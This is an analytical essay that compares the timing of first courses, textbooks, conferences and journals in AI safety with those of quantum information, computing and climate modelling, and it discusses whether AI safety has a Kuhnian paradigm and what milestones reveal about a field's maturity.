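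A scientific institute in Turin organised several small meetings of quantum computing researchers in the 1990s, but these were more like the Puerto Rico meeting on AI safety than an open conference. The 1992 workshop on physics and computation in Dallas is a better candidate for the field's first conference, because it was held again in 1994 and 1996. But it covered the physics of every kind of computer, so it gives only the lenient date.

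By a strict definition, quantum information processing got its first standalone conference in January 1998, when researchers met at Aarhus in Denmark for a workshop on quantum algorithms. The workshop was held again the next year and became the annual Quantum Information Processing conference (QIP), which is still the main meeting for theorists in the field. QIP does not publish proceedings, so its speakers publish their results elsewhere.

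Two journals followed, *Quantum Information & Computation* in 2001 and *Quantum Information Processing* in 2002. Physics journals had been publishing quantum information papers for years, and the full version of Shor's algorithm came out in an established computing journal in 1997, so the field did not need its own journals in the way that alignment theorists say they need theirs. The new journals probably helped most with papers that combined physics and computing, which neither subject's reviewers could judge alone. In 2017 researchers founded *Quantum*, which has volunteer editors and is supported by modest author fees. The Alignment Journal's founders regard it as the most successful new physics journal of the past 20 years.

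In computing, a society came before the journal. Harvard and the US Navy held a symposium on large calculating machines in January 1947, where Samuel Caldwell of MIT spoke of the need for an association of people interested in them. Edmund Berkeley, an insurance company employee, took up the idea, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) was founded at Columbia University that September. In December its members met at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, the army base where ENIAC had been moved.

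Computing's first standalone conference dates from 1947, when the ACM began a series of national meetings. Harvard's symposium was also first held that year, and met again in 1949. Requiring a modern call for papers would be too strict for the 1940s, when so few people had built a computer that organisers could write to most of them. It is enough that anyone interested could join the ACM.

The *Journal of the ACM* began in 1954. An older quarterly, *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation*, had carried news and articles about calculating machines since 1943, but it started as a guide to printed tables of numbers. It also predates the 1945 report from which computing took off, which suggests that it belonged to an earlier subject. AI safety's nearest equivalent to the ACM is IASEAI, which is far younger and has yet to start a journal.

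Climate modellers held important meetings early on but did not have a conference of their own. In October 1955 von Neumann gathered meteorologists at Princeton to discuss how to simulate the general circulation of the atmosphere, prompted by an experiment that Phillips published the next year. In 1974 an international research programme held a two-week study conference near Stockholm on the physical basis of climate and climate modelling, where specialists identified what the models omitted, including much of the behaviour of clouds and oceans. It was the first large meeting with climate modelling in its title, but the organisers chose the participants and did not repeat it.

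Most climate modellers now present their work at the large annual meetings of geophysicists and meteorologists. Since the 1990s the US National Center for Atmospheric Research has also run a yearly workshop for people who develop and use its shared model, but it covers only that family of models. Climate modelling therefore became a large and influential field without a standalone conference, a milestone AI safety reached in 2025.

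On a lenient count, climate modelling got its first journal in 1977, when the climatologist Stephen Schneider founded *Climatic Change*, though it also covered how a changing climate affects societies. *Climate Dynamics*, which first appeared in 1986, kept to the physical system and published a lot of modelling work. The American Meteorological Society's *Journal of Climate* followed in 1988. These journals had little room for the details of how a model works, and modellers could not easily publish long descriptions of their code until *Geoscientific Model Development* began in 2008.

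## The intervals side by side

AI safety took off in 2016 and got its first textbook in 2024, a lag of 8 years. Quantum information took off in 1994 and got Nielsen and Chuang's textbook in 2000, a lag of 6 years. The lag is 4 years if the first textbook was Williams and Clearwater's *Explorations in Quantum Computing* (1998).

Each interval in the table is the year of the milestone minus the year the field took off, which is 2016 for AI safety, 1994 for quantum information, 1945 for computer science and 1956 for climate modelling. The first figure in each cell is based on the strict date, and figures in brackets are based on the main alternatives, which are usually lenient dates. A negative figure means the milestone came before take-off.

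| Years from take-off to first | AI safety | Quantum information | Computer science | Climate modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit course | 0 (2) | at most 3 (−10) | 2 to 4 (5 to 8) | no date |
| Workshop | 0 (−1) | no close match | no close match | no date |
| Structured curriculum | 5 (3) | no date | 1 | no date |
| Textbook | 8 (6) | 6 (4) | 5 to 8 (3) | 30 (5) |
| Standalone conference | 9 (8) | at least 5 (4 or −2) | 2 | none in 70 years |
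| Journal | 10 | 7 | 9 (−2) | 30 (21) |

Some of the dates for computing are approximate, so "the late 1940s" here means 1947 to 1949 and "the early 1950s" means 1950 to 1953. The climate column is half empty because climate modellers trained as meteorologists and met at meteorology conferences.

Two of the cells for quantum information are less certain than the rest. Preskill's course at Caltech began in 1997, 3 years after take-off, but it may not have been the first. The online bookseller AbeBooks says Williams and Clearwater's book grew out of a course that Williams taught to students of theoretical computer science. He presumably taught it before the book came out in 1998, and possibly before Preskill started, so the lag is 3 years at most.

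The conference lag depends on whether meetings with only invited speakers count. BRICS (1998), the Danish research centre that hosted the first QIP workshop in Aarhus, announced a week of invited talks. DePaul University (1998), which hosted the second, called it an invitation-only meeting of the field's hundred foremost thinkers. The strict standard requires a conference to take submitted papers. QIP does so now, but it can't have met that standard before 1999 and probably didn't until 2000 or later. The 1998 Aarhus meeting therefore counts only under the lenient standard.

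AI safety got its first course and its first workshop in the year it took off. Computing and quantum information may each have taken two or three years to get a course. AI safety took longer than either field to get a conference or a journal, although its first journal took only a year longer than computing's.

### Counting from the first idea

The lag from a field's first idea equals the lag from its take-off plus the gap between the first idea and take-off. That gap was 9 years in computing, 21 in quantum information, 34 in climate modelling and 56 in AI safety. Adding it to the textbook lags gives very different figures.

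| Years to the first textbook | AI safety | Quantum information | Computer science | Climate modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From take-off, strict | 8 | 6 | 5 to 8 | 30 |
| From take-off, lenient | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| From first idea, strict | 64 | 27 | 14 to 17 | 64 |
| From first idea, lenient | 62 | 25 | 12 | 39 |

The gap between AI safety and quantum information grows from 2 years to 37. This is mainly because hardly anyone worked on the problem Wiener described for most of the 56 years after his article, so there was little need for a textbook.

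AI safety and climate modelling both took 64 years by the strict dates, but the tie depends on the choice of starting years. AI safety took 59 years if counted from Good's 1965 paper on machines that design better machines, and climate modelling took 90 if counted from Arrhenius in 1896. Quantum information drops from 27 years to 19 if Feynman's 1981 talk counts as the first idea. With any of these changes, AI safety still took longer than quantum information and computing.

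### Which orderings hold up

Computing and quantum information both got textbooks sooner than climate modelling in all four rows of the second table. Quantum information also got them sooner than AI safety in all four. Computing got them sooner than AI safety in three rows, and in the strict row from take-off it took either less time or the same time.

AI safety got its first textbook 22 years faster than climate modelling by the strict dates, counting from take-off, but 23 years slower by the lenient dates, counting from the first idea. About half of the 45-year difference between these results depends on whether Thompson's 1961 weather textbook counts, and the rest comes from the choice of starting point.

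AI safety took longer to get a journal than quantum information or computing did, whether counted from the first idea or from take-off. From the first idea, it took 66 years, against 28 for quantum information and 18 for computing. The comparison with climate modelling again depends on the starting point. Climate modelling took longer than AI safety from take-off (30 years against 10) but slightly less time from the first idea (64 years against 66).

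Computing got its first conference sooner than AI safety did by both measures. So did quantum information, unless QIP first took open submissions in 2003 or later, in which case its strict lag from take-off would equal or exceed AI safety's. AI safety is ahead of climate modelling by any count, because climate modellers never started their own conference.

How AI safety ranks on time to a first course depends on whether the interval starts at take-off or at the first idea. From take-off, AI safety was the quickest of the three fields with a date, or about level with the others if its first course was in 2018. From the first idea, it was the slowest, at 56 years, compared with at most 24 for quantum information and 11 to 13 for computing.

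AI safety took longer than quantum information to get a textbook and a journal, on both clocks and by both definitions of "first". But measured from take-off, the textbook lags differ by two years, and modest changes to the start dates remove that difference. If AI safety took off in 2018, the strict lags are equal. If it took off in 2020, when the number of researchers began to climb, its textbook took 4 years and quantum information was the slower field.

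The take-off date for quantum information is also uncertain. *Introduction to Quantum Information Processing* credits Shor's factoring algorithm with finally convincing a larger community that the subject mattered, which supports 1994. But the population model that Bettencourt and his colleagues fitted to the field worked best with growth starting in 1990, which would put the textbook 10 years after take-off. Small changes in the dates can reverse the order, so it is fairer to say that the two fields took about equally long from take-off to textbook.

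### The order of milestones within each field

The choice of start date doesn't affect the order of a field's milestones or the gaps between them.

| Field | Milestones in order, by strict date |
|---|---|
| AI safety | course and workshop (2016), curriculum (2021), textbook (2024), conference (2025), journal (2026) |
| Quantum information | course (by 1997), textbook (2000), journal (2001); conference in 1999 or later |
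| Computer science | curriculum (1946), conference (1947), course (late 1940s), textbook (early 1950s), journal (1954) |
| Climate modelling | textbook and journal (both 1986) |

In the three fields with dates for both, the first course came before the first textbook. No field had a journal before it had a textbook, except computing under the lenient dates. *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation* began in 1943, five years before Goldstine and von Neumann finished their reports on programming.

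AI safety's lenient dates give the same order as its strict ones, except that the workshop comes before the course, because the AAAI workshop on ethics took place in January 2015.

AI safety's milestones are also more spread out. Its first textbook came 8 years after its first course, compared with 3 years in quantum information and between 1 and 6 in computing. Its first journal came 10 years after its first course, compared with 4 years in quantum information and 5 to 7 in computing. Counting from Columbia's 2018 course instead of Berkeley's shortens AI safety's gaps to 6 and 8 years, which are still at least as long as those in the other two fields.

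An earlier quantum course would narrow the difference. If Williams taught his in 1995, for example, quantum information's gaps are 5 and 6 years. They are longer than AI safety's only if Feynman's 1984 course counts, and most of that course was about ordinary computing.

Computing had a conference before it had a textbook, whereas AI safety had a textbook first. It isn't clear which came first in quantum information, because that depends on the year QIP opened its programme.

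### Meetings before take-off

Researchers sometimes meet before the result that makes their field take off. The Endicott House meeting of 1981 came 13 years before quantum information's take-off date. The table omits it because it was a single event, but Shor's *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022) describes the Physics and Computation meetings of 1992, 1994 and 1996 as follow-ups to it. Counting them all as one series would change the lenient conference lag from −2 years to −13.

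Shor also recalls that the October 1994 workshop on quantum computation in Turin was the second or third in a series that began with a handful of people and grew every year until it no longer fitted the building. The series therefore probably started in 1992 or 1993, again before take-off.

These early meetings could help a field take off, though not always directly. Shor was a final-year student at Caltech when Feynman was preparing his 1981 talk there, but he heard nothing about it and didn't read the paper until much later. In 1992 he heard Umesh Vazirani speak at Bell Labs on quantum Turing machines and started looking for a real problem that a quantum computer could solve faster.

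He made little progress until he read a paper by Daniel Simon, in which a quantum computer finds a hidden repeating pattern in a function much faster than any ordinary computer could. Shor saw the paper as a member of the programme committee for the 1994 Symposium on Theory of Computing. He argued for it, but the committee rejected it. He knew that another famous problem, the discrete logarithm, could also be solved by finding a repeating pattern. By April 1994 he had solved that problem, and he solved factoring later in the week of his first talk on the discrete logarithm.

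A conference can come two years before a field's take-off (a lag of −2 years) without the take-off date being wrong, because the people who start a take-off must already have been talking to somebody. A few people may have organised early, as AI safety researchers did at the 2015 workshop in Austin. All these lags are positive when counted from the first idea, because in all four fields someone stated a problem before anyone held a meeting on it.

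### Limits of the comparison

With only three fields to compare against, having the longest or second-longest textbook lag is very weak evidence that AI safety is unusual. If all four lags were random draws from the same distribution, AI safety's would be the longest a quarter of the time and one of the two longest half of the time.

The three fields were also chosen by someone who already knew they had succeeded. A subject that attracted a few enthusiasts in 1970 and disappeared without getting a textbook would be hard to find, and the table includes none. Leaving such fields out probably makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. Hindsight also affects the start dates. Historians choose 1994 because they know what Shor's algorithm led to, but "Concrete Problems" is only ten years old, and a historian writing in 2050 may choose a different paper.

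Counting in whole years distorts small differences. ILIAD held its first conference at the end of August 2024, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first on 6 and 7 February 2025. ICT4Peace (2025), a participant, confirms the February dates. The two conferences were about five months apart, but their lags are 8 and 9 years. The gap between the textbook lags is 2 years by the same count, but could be as short as 15 months. "Concrete Problems" came out in June 2016, and Hendrycks's textbook was online by May 2024, just under 8 years later. Shor found his algorithm in April 1994, and Nielsen and Chuang's book came out in 2000, between 5 years 9 months and 6 years 8 months later, depending on the month.

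The records are also uneven, and more have probably been lost from the 1940s than from the 2010s. Losing the record of an early course can only make a field's first course look later than it was, so the older fields' lags are more likely to be too long than too short.

Sources also conflict on the early books about quantum computing. *Bibliographical Notes*, a reading list from the University of Auckland, calls Williams and Clearwater's book the first monograph on the subject, while AbeBooks describes it as a textbook for advanced students. In the front matter of the tenth-anniversary edition of Nielsen and Chuang's book, the physicist Chris Fuchs wrote that no earlier book existed, but Bennett's endorsement a few lines later mentions Gruska's.

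The record of AI safety has gaps too, and its forums are only part of the reason. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) found that researchers also shared work in semi-public manuscripts and instant messages. A 2017 reading group on a private chat server, for example, might have met the definition of a structured curriculum and left no trace.

New publishing technology changes what counts as a milestone. In the 1940s, Goldstine and von Neumann had to send out their reports on paper. If an online text counts, as Hendrycks's does, Preskill's online lecture notes could be quantum information's first full textbook. He added a seventh chapter, on error correction, in 1999, which would make the strict lag 5 years instead of 6.

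The change is larger for journals. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI Alignment Forum* dates the forum's official launch to 29 October 2018. If the forum served as a journal, AI safety's lag falls from 10 years to 2, the shortest strict lag in that row. The same entry traces the forum to an earlier site from about 2015, which would make the lag −1. Neither site published a permanent version of a paper that a university would count, so the strict figure remains 10. It becomes 11 or more if the lag is measured to the Alignment Journal's first article and that article appears after 2026.

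AI safety researchers could also use machine learning's conferences from the start, so they had less need for one of their own. Quantum information researchers had existing conferences too, such as the computing conference where Shor presented his algorithm, yet they started QIP only 4 years after take-off. The first computer builders had no large computing conference to join in 1947, which is probably one reason they founded the ACM so soon.

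## What early milestones say about a field's maturity

People who time a field's first textbook or conference often want to know how mature the field is. Inferring AI safety's maturity from these dates takes five steps.

1. A field gets textbooks and conferences only when it has settled knowledge and a community of researchers.
2. AI safety has textbooks and a conference.
3. So AI safety has settled knowledge and a community of researchers.
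4. AI safety took about as long to get these things as earlier fields did.
5. So AI safety is maturing at a normal pace.

Step 2 is true even by strict definitions. Step 4 is roughly true of textbooks counting from take-off, but false counting from the first idea. Step 1 is the weakest because of the word "only". Without that word, a field could have a textbook and no settled knowledge, and step 3 would not follow. Few people would deny that AI safety has a community, since hundreds of people work on it full time and publish at the same conferences. It is much less clear whether the field has settled knowledge.

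### Kuhn's account of textbooks

The best-known support for step 1 comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which uses the word "paradigm" for an achievement that draws researchers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. One of his examples is electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of it as important experimenters. One group thought it was a fluid and tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won most of the others over. After that, writers on electricity no longer had to defend their starting assumptions in every book and could do more detailed experiments.

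Kuhn wrote that an increasing reliance on textbooks always accompanied a field's first paradigm. In his chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, he wrote that specialist journals, specialist societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum usually did too. These are most of the milestones AI safety reached between 2016 and 2026.

But Kuhn excluded medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a need outside the subject. He also thought the link had weakened recently, because journals and societies had gained prestige and people might want them for that alone. Both points apply to AI safety. Its founders wanted to prevent a harm, and the Alignment Journal's founders knew that universities respect archival publication. Kuhn's account therefore gives little reason to infer a paradigm from AI safety's textbooks.

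Kuhn argued that fields produce textbooks once they have a paradigm, but it does not follow that a field with a textbook has a paradigm. A field can get a textbook early if someone will pay for it, as donors did for the *AI Safety Atlas*.

Textbooks can make a field look more settled than it is. Kuhn thought they often misled readers about history by presenting earlier scientists as working on today's problems. Newton did something similar when he credited Galileo with discovering that gravity's steady pull makes the distance a body falls grow with the square of the time, although Galileo seldom wrote about forces. Dating AI safety from Wiener's 1960 article risks the same mistake, since Wiener was writing about automation in general.

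### Is AI safety pre-paradigmatic?

Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, writes in *Pre-paradigmatic* that people often call agent foundations, and alignment more generally, pre-paradigmatic. The term means that researchers have not agreed on a set of concepts, theories and methods.

A newcomer who read only the introductory material on AI safety would probably not expect experts to disagree about the main threat, but there is some evidence that they do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how advanced AI might go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but opposition to that view was more common than the interviewer had expected. Seventeen people are too few to measure how the field as a whole is split.

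Researchers disagree even about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines it as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many researchers would probably accept this definition, but in practice they often treat work on some kinds of harm as marginal or as a different subject.

Kuhn thought that people who share a paradigm have learned from the same examples. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 47 per cent of AI experts knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Academics and people in industry had rarely heard the more theoretical terms, and safety researchers knew less about some difficult machine-learning ideas, such as Markov random fields, which represent how variables depend on one another. Outsiders' unfamiliarity with the field doesn't show that safety researchers disagree among themselves,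 but most AI safety papers appear at machine-learning conferences, so outsiders probably review many of them.

Quantum computing fits Kuhn's description better. Shor's algorithm was an achievement that drew people in and left them further problems, such as which other calculations a quantum computer could speed up, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was a list of questions. AI safety's closest equivalent to Shor's algorithm is probably training on human feedback, which companies now use to make chatbots helpful. But this method "won and dissolved into mainstream ML", according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, so its success did not give safety researchers a foundation of their own.

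Settled knowledge also has to survive checking by other people. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers on subjects from human feedback to interpretability. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. The test also probably misses some checking, because a paper cannot cite a replication published later.

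### Replies to the charge

Dovetail adds that researchers do agree on a cluster of problems that need a paradigm. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this. Its contributors agreed on a list of priorities that includes how to define a system's purpose, verify that the system meets it, and assess the risk of losing control. This agreement is real, but it is easy to reach because a committee can put everyone's priorities on its list. The rival schools of optics before Newton also had a subject in common, light, but no shared paradigm.

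Lee Sharkey argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI safety, inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience, which studies brains as systems that compute. Researchers in both subjects look for the inputs that make one unit respond most strongly, and both disable parts of a network to see what changes.

Sharkey describes two waves of work on artificial networks. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks had parts a person could interpret, but they also found many single units that responded to several unrelated things. From 2022 they dealt with this by treating each feature as a pattern spread across many units. Their main tool, sparse dictionary learning, describes a network's activity at any moment as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. By 2025 this approach had problems too. A longer list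 tends to split one feature into several, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey thinks a crisis has begun, in Kuhn's sense of a period when researchers question their basic assumptions.

Sharkey admits that whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic depends on which parent field one chooses. He writes that, as a branch of machine learning, it could fairly be called pre-paradigmatic. By the dates in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, the textbooks of 2024 came out shortly before some researchers lost confidence in the prevailing approach. Kuhn expected authors to rewrite textbooks after each revolution, but in AI safety one branch may have a revolution every few years, which would make textbooks hard to keep up to date.

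Another reply is that AI safety has acquired a paradigm, but a bad one. According to *What just happened?*, a critical history of the past decade, alignment researchers developed a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm that helped the three leading AGI companies advance in the name of safety. If so, agreement on how to work would be a sign of a field's maturity but not of its success, because a field can agree on its methods and still move away from its purpose.

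Figures in *A genealogy of AI safety* are consistent with one school having prevailed over the others. Foundations and strategy made up 67 per cent of the events it records for 2005 to 2013 and 6 per cent for 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. The whole field has grown, so this falling share does not mean that fewer people work on foundations. Kuhn wrote that people who reject a new paradigm must work in isolation or join another group. The Alignment Journal and ILIAD both concentrate on theory, so some of AI safety's newest institutions may be signs of a school splitting off rather than of the field maturing.

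### Ten fields and 29 factors

Kuhn worked from selected episodes. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment used a more systematic method, though they studied only ten fields: AI, fusion power, quantum computing, solid-state batteries, RNA vaccines, DNA nanotechnology, genetic circuits, clean meat (meat grown from cells), atomically precise manufacturing, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a programme to repair the damage of ageing.

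For each field and each year, usually from 1920 to 2020, the researchers recorded whether each of 29 factors was present. For example, they counted early prototypes as present once somebody had built a device that did at least part of what the full technology would do. They counted risk-tolerant funding as present once the field received more than $1 million a year, at 1990 prices, from sources that accepted the risk of failure.

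They judged a field self-sustaining when it could expect steady money from varied sources, many groups were asking for that money, and it had a clear identity, meaning shared goals, shared basic knowledge and agreement on the main problems. Their definition therefore already includes some of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm.

Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, a median of 18 years after their origin. Genetic circuits was the quickest at 5 years and clean meat the slowest at 63, while the six in between took 16, 16, 17, 19, 26 and 26 years. The remaining two, atomically precise manufacturing and SENS, were not self-sustaining after 31 years in one case and 40 in the other.

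A commenter suspected that the extremes came from counting clean meat from the first idea but genetic circuits from a later stage. Snodin replied that both counts began when someone started working on the technology, which for clean meat was in the 1950s.

These figures vary too widely to show whether AI safety is late. If it began in about 2000, when Yudkowsky and his backers founded the Singularity Institute, the median time to become self-sustaining would have ended in 2018, the shortest in 2005, and the longest would end in 2063.

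| When the factors were present | Factors |
|---|---|
| By the time most fields became self-sustaining, but seldom 20 years earlier | Risk-tolerant funding, practical designs, early prototypes, a network of researchers, a high-profile paper, a sense that progress was possible and would matter, powerful people who wanted the technology |
| Often still missing when a field became self-sustaining | A prestigious advocate, international competition, commercial products, intuitive appeal, public awareness |
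| In all eight successful fields at that point, but in neither of the others in 2020 | Early prototypes, no pushback from mainstream scientists |

The number of factors present was also a fairly good guide to whether a field would become self-sustaining in the next year. A field with fewer than 13 was unlikely to, and one with more than 20 was quite likely to, unless it had already had that many for a long time.

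Snodin names 25 of the 29 factors in his report, and none of them is a textbook, course, journal or conference. The closest is the network of researchers, which needed only about five people in regular contact. But his general impression from reading the histories was that creating a community through conferences, talks and research programmes was often a major step, as in AI, fusion power and quantum computing. Many early AI researchers first met at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956.

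Snodin and Kinniment did not test whether textbooks predict success, but they judged that quantum computing was self-sustaining by 1996, when the US government first publicly invited research proposals. The QIP conference, the first textbooks and the first journals all came later, so in quantum computing, at least, most of the milestones followed success.

The study's biggest problem is how the two researchers chose its fields. They chose ones they knew or could easily read about, and they favoured large fields, which may take unusually long to establish themselves. Snodin thinks he and Kinniment probably picked their two unsuccessful fields because they knew the effective altruism, rationalist and futurist communities, where people like ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject. AI safety developed in the same communities, so these two fields may be more relevant to it than two unsuccessful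 fields chosen at random.

The records are also biased towards well-documented fields, because the researchers often marked a factor as absent when they found no evidence of it. Snodin tried dropping three fields at random and shifting the establishment dates by a few years. The number of factors was still linked to success, but with only eight successes, the link is weak evidence about causes.

### Molecular nanotechnology

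Atomically precise manufacturing, also called molecular nanotechnology, is the proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines called assemblers. It is a hard case for step 1 because it reached several milestones early and then stalled.

In spring 1988 the engineer Eric Drexler taught CS404, a Stanford course on nanotechnology. Martin Rinard, a graduate student who took it, reviewed it for CDA News in *Seminal Book on Nanotechnology Inspires New Course at Stanford*. The class studied designs that existed only on paper, including a computer that would calculate by sliding molecular rods through tunnels in a solid block. Rinard thought the machines would work if anyone could build them, because Drexler used mathematical models of molecules and left large margins for error. But nobody knew how to build them, and Rinard found Drexler's plan, in which simple assemblers would build better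 ones, plausible but too sketchy to judge.

Rinard enjoyed the course and wanted every science curriculum to include something like it. He noticed that most science courses focus on known techniques and results, whereas this one involved speculating about the future. Stanford was evidently willing to list a course on a subject with almost no settled results.

The first conference followed on 27 to 29 October 1989. It drew 150 people from three continents, including researchers from IBM, Bell Labs, DuPont and the University of Tokyo, according to *1989*, a history by the Foresight Institute, the non-profit that Drexler co-founded. Stanford's computer science department hosted it and DuPont gave money, according to the institute's conference page. Participants came by invitation, so the meeting would not count as a standalone conference by the strict standard. Some speakers presented experiments,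 such as a protein designed from scratch, but more than half the talks were about policy, the theory of computation, social effects and Drexler's assemblers, according to MIT Technology Review.

Public criticism of nanotechnology came after both the course and the conference. *Whole Earth Review* published a debate by Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy (1990), which Kevin Kelly introduced with relief because nobody had been publicly asking whether the science could work. MIT Press published the conference proceedings in 1992. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* argues that molecular machines are feasible, so it is closer to a research monograph than a textbook.

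Drexler's field did not thrive as its milestones up to 1992 would have suggested. In 2003, when the US government wrote its existing National Nanotechnology Initiative into law, it largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Snodin and Kinniment judged that the field was still not self-sustaining in 2020.

One possible reason is that assemblers are impractical. Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes on a conversation with Drexler describe an expert assessment that found no fundamental problem with the analysis in *Nanosystems* but held that such analysis could not be conclusive. The assessors recommended more research, but someone removed that recommendation from the executive summary. This is Drexler's account, so it may be more favorable to the book than the assessors were.

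Muehlhauser's case studies for Open Philanthropy suggest that the advocates also made mistakes. They courted the public before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of the chemists they needed to recruit. He is very unsure how much this mattered, since the technology's doubtful feasibility might explain everything. Donors kept the field going, and the Foresight Institute's *Molecular Nanotechnology Grant* still offers money for speculative projects.

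Like this field, AI safety began with thought experiments, reached the public through a popular book and relied on a few donors. But AI safety researchers can now run experiments on working AI systems, and mainstream conferences accept hundreds of their papers. Both failed fields lacked these two things, so in these respects AI safety looks more like the successful fields. The comparison on prototypes is loose, though, because a method that keeps today's models safe may not work on much more capable ones.

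A field can also fail less obviously, by growing under its original name while work on its founding problem stalls. Nanotechnology is now a large subject, but most of it is chemistry and materials science that has little to do with assemblers. The same could happen to AI safety.

### Climate modelling

Climate modelling is a hard case for the opposite reason. In 1979 the White House science office wanted to know whether to take warnings about carbon dioxide seriously, and the US National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under Jule Charney. The panel compared results from Manabe's group and from James Hansen's group at NASA, and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The next year Congress passed a law requiring a fuller study. The first textbook devoted to climate modelling did not come out until 1986.

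Governments were slow to act on this advice, so the modellers influenced what officials knew more than what they did. Still, their field was mature enough, even without its own textbook, for them to give a government a useful estimate with an honest margin of error.

Climate modellers could work without a textbook of their own because weather textbooks had already taught them the equations and numerical methods. A field's first textbook can therefore come late because the field is close to an older one, rather than because its knowledge is unsettled. This may also apply to the robustness side of AI safety, whose researchers could learn most of their methods from machine-learning textbooks.

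AI safety researchers were also advising governments before they had a general textbook. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year before Hendrycks's book came out.

### Causes, signs and patient money

Some milestones help a field grow, some show that it has already grown, and some show only that somebody was willing to fund them.

Muehlhauser's best example of teaching that helped a field grow is law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. Drawing on a history by Steven Teles, he describes how Henry Manne raised money for seminars that taught economics to American law professors and judges. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one. Of the 33 fellows in a related programme, 16 went on to academic posts. But Manne's teachers could use methods that economists already accepted and few people had applied to law. One scholar recalled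 that doing great work in the field was easy. Courses may do less for a field whose methods are still in doubt.

Donors can also start institutions that last. Bioethics received roughly $10 million to $20 million from donors from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Some of that money supported the Hastings Center, whose *Hastings Center Report* soon became the field's leading journal. Muehlhauser's impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without the funding.

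In other cases the institutions follow success. According to Linköping University, a study of 22 areas of the life sciences in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, starting in 1750, found that money and prestige went to areas where competition for academic jobs was already the most intense. Universities that behave like this are good at supporting ideas close to what they already do but may overlook unusual ones, so a sound but unusual field could get its courses and posts late.

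Patient funders can make up for this. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation put almost all his budget into a field that had no name until he called it "molecular biology" in 1938, according to FreakTakes' *Turning risk appetite into impact*. The funding produced little in the early years, but the field became one of the great successes of twentieth-century science. But molecular nanotechnology had patient funders too. In Snodin and Kinniment's data, all eight successful fields had risk-tolerant funding before they became self-sustaining, and the other two had it for at least a decade.

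A milestone is better evidence of maturity when it needs the agreement of people with no stake in the field. A department that makes a subject compulsory has to give up teaching time, and a commercial publisher that commissions a textbook expects to sell it. AI safety's main textbooks and its journal mostly needed the agreement of donors, so they are weaker evidence than the bioethics courses that medical schools came to require. There is better evidence in one count of conference papers, where established safety organisations and funders backed fewer than one in six of the safety papers by 2026.

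A commenter on Snodin's study pointed out that a field could count as self-sustaining while relying on money from companies that want to influence its results, and that it might then do less good than a field funded by a few well-chosen donors. Many AI safety researchers now work for the companies whose systems they study.

A field's independence is easiest to judge when it loses a major funder. Clean meat lost much of its Dutch government money in about 2009, and Snodin and Kinniment thought it could still have faded away in 2010. By 2013 it had new start-ups and dozens of laboratories. AI safety had a smaller shock in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its affiliated Future Fund stopped making grants. The number of safety researchers kept rising, but ChatGPT came out the same month and brought in new money and interest. Coefficient Giving, a far older supporter,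 kept funding the field throughout, so nobody yet knows how it would manage without that money.
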